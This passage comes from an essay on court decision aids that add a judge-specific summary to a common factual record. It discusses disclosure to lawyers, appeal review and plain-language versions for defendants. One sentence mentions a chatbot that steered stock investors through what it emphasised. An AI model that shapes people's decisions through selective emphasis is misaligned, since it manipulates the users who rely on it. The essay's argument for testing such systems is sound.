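It is harder to decide whether the lawyers should see the addition too. If they don't, an appeal court can't know everything that influenced the ruling. If they do, they will learn how the system has profiled the judge and can choose their arguments to suit. The court can avoid most of this problem by basing the addition on questions the judge asks in the case at hand, rather than on a stored profile. But judges don't ask about things they wrongly think they know. A judge who is sure that the arrest led to a conviction won't ask how it ended, so the common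 part has to state the outcome for everyone.

The combination has other weaknesses. A judge in a hurry may read only the addition, so the common part should come first. The addition could still steer the judge by what it emphasizes, as the chatbot did with stock investors, so the court would have to test it. And a page written for judges and lawyers may mean little to the defendant, who needs a plain-language version of the same facts.

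Even so, an appeal court would have more information than it has now. If a judge cited the earlier arrest as the reason for detention, the appeal court could see that the judge had read that the arrest ended without a charge, and could ask why the ruling didn't address that.
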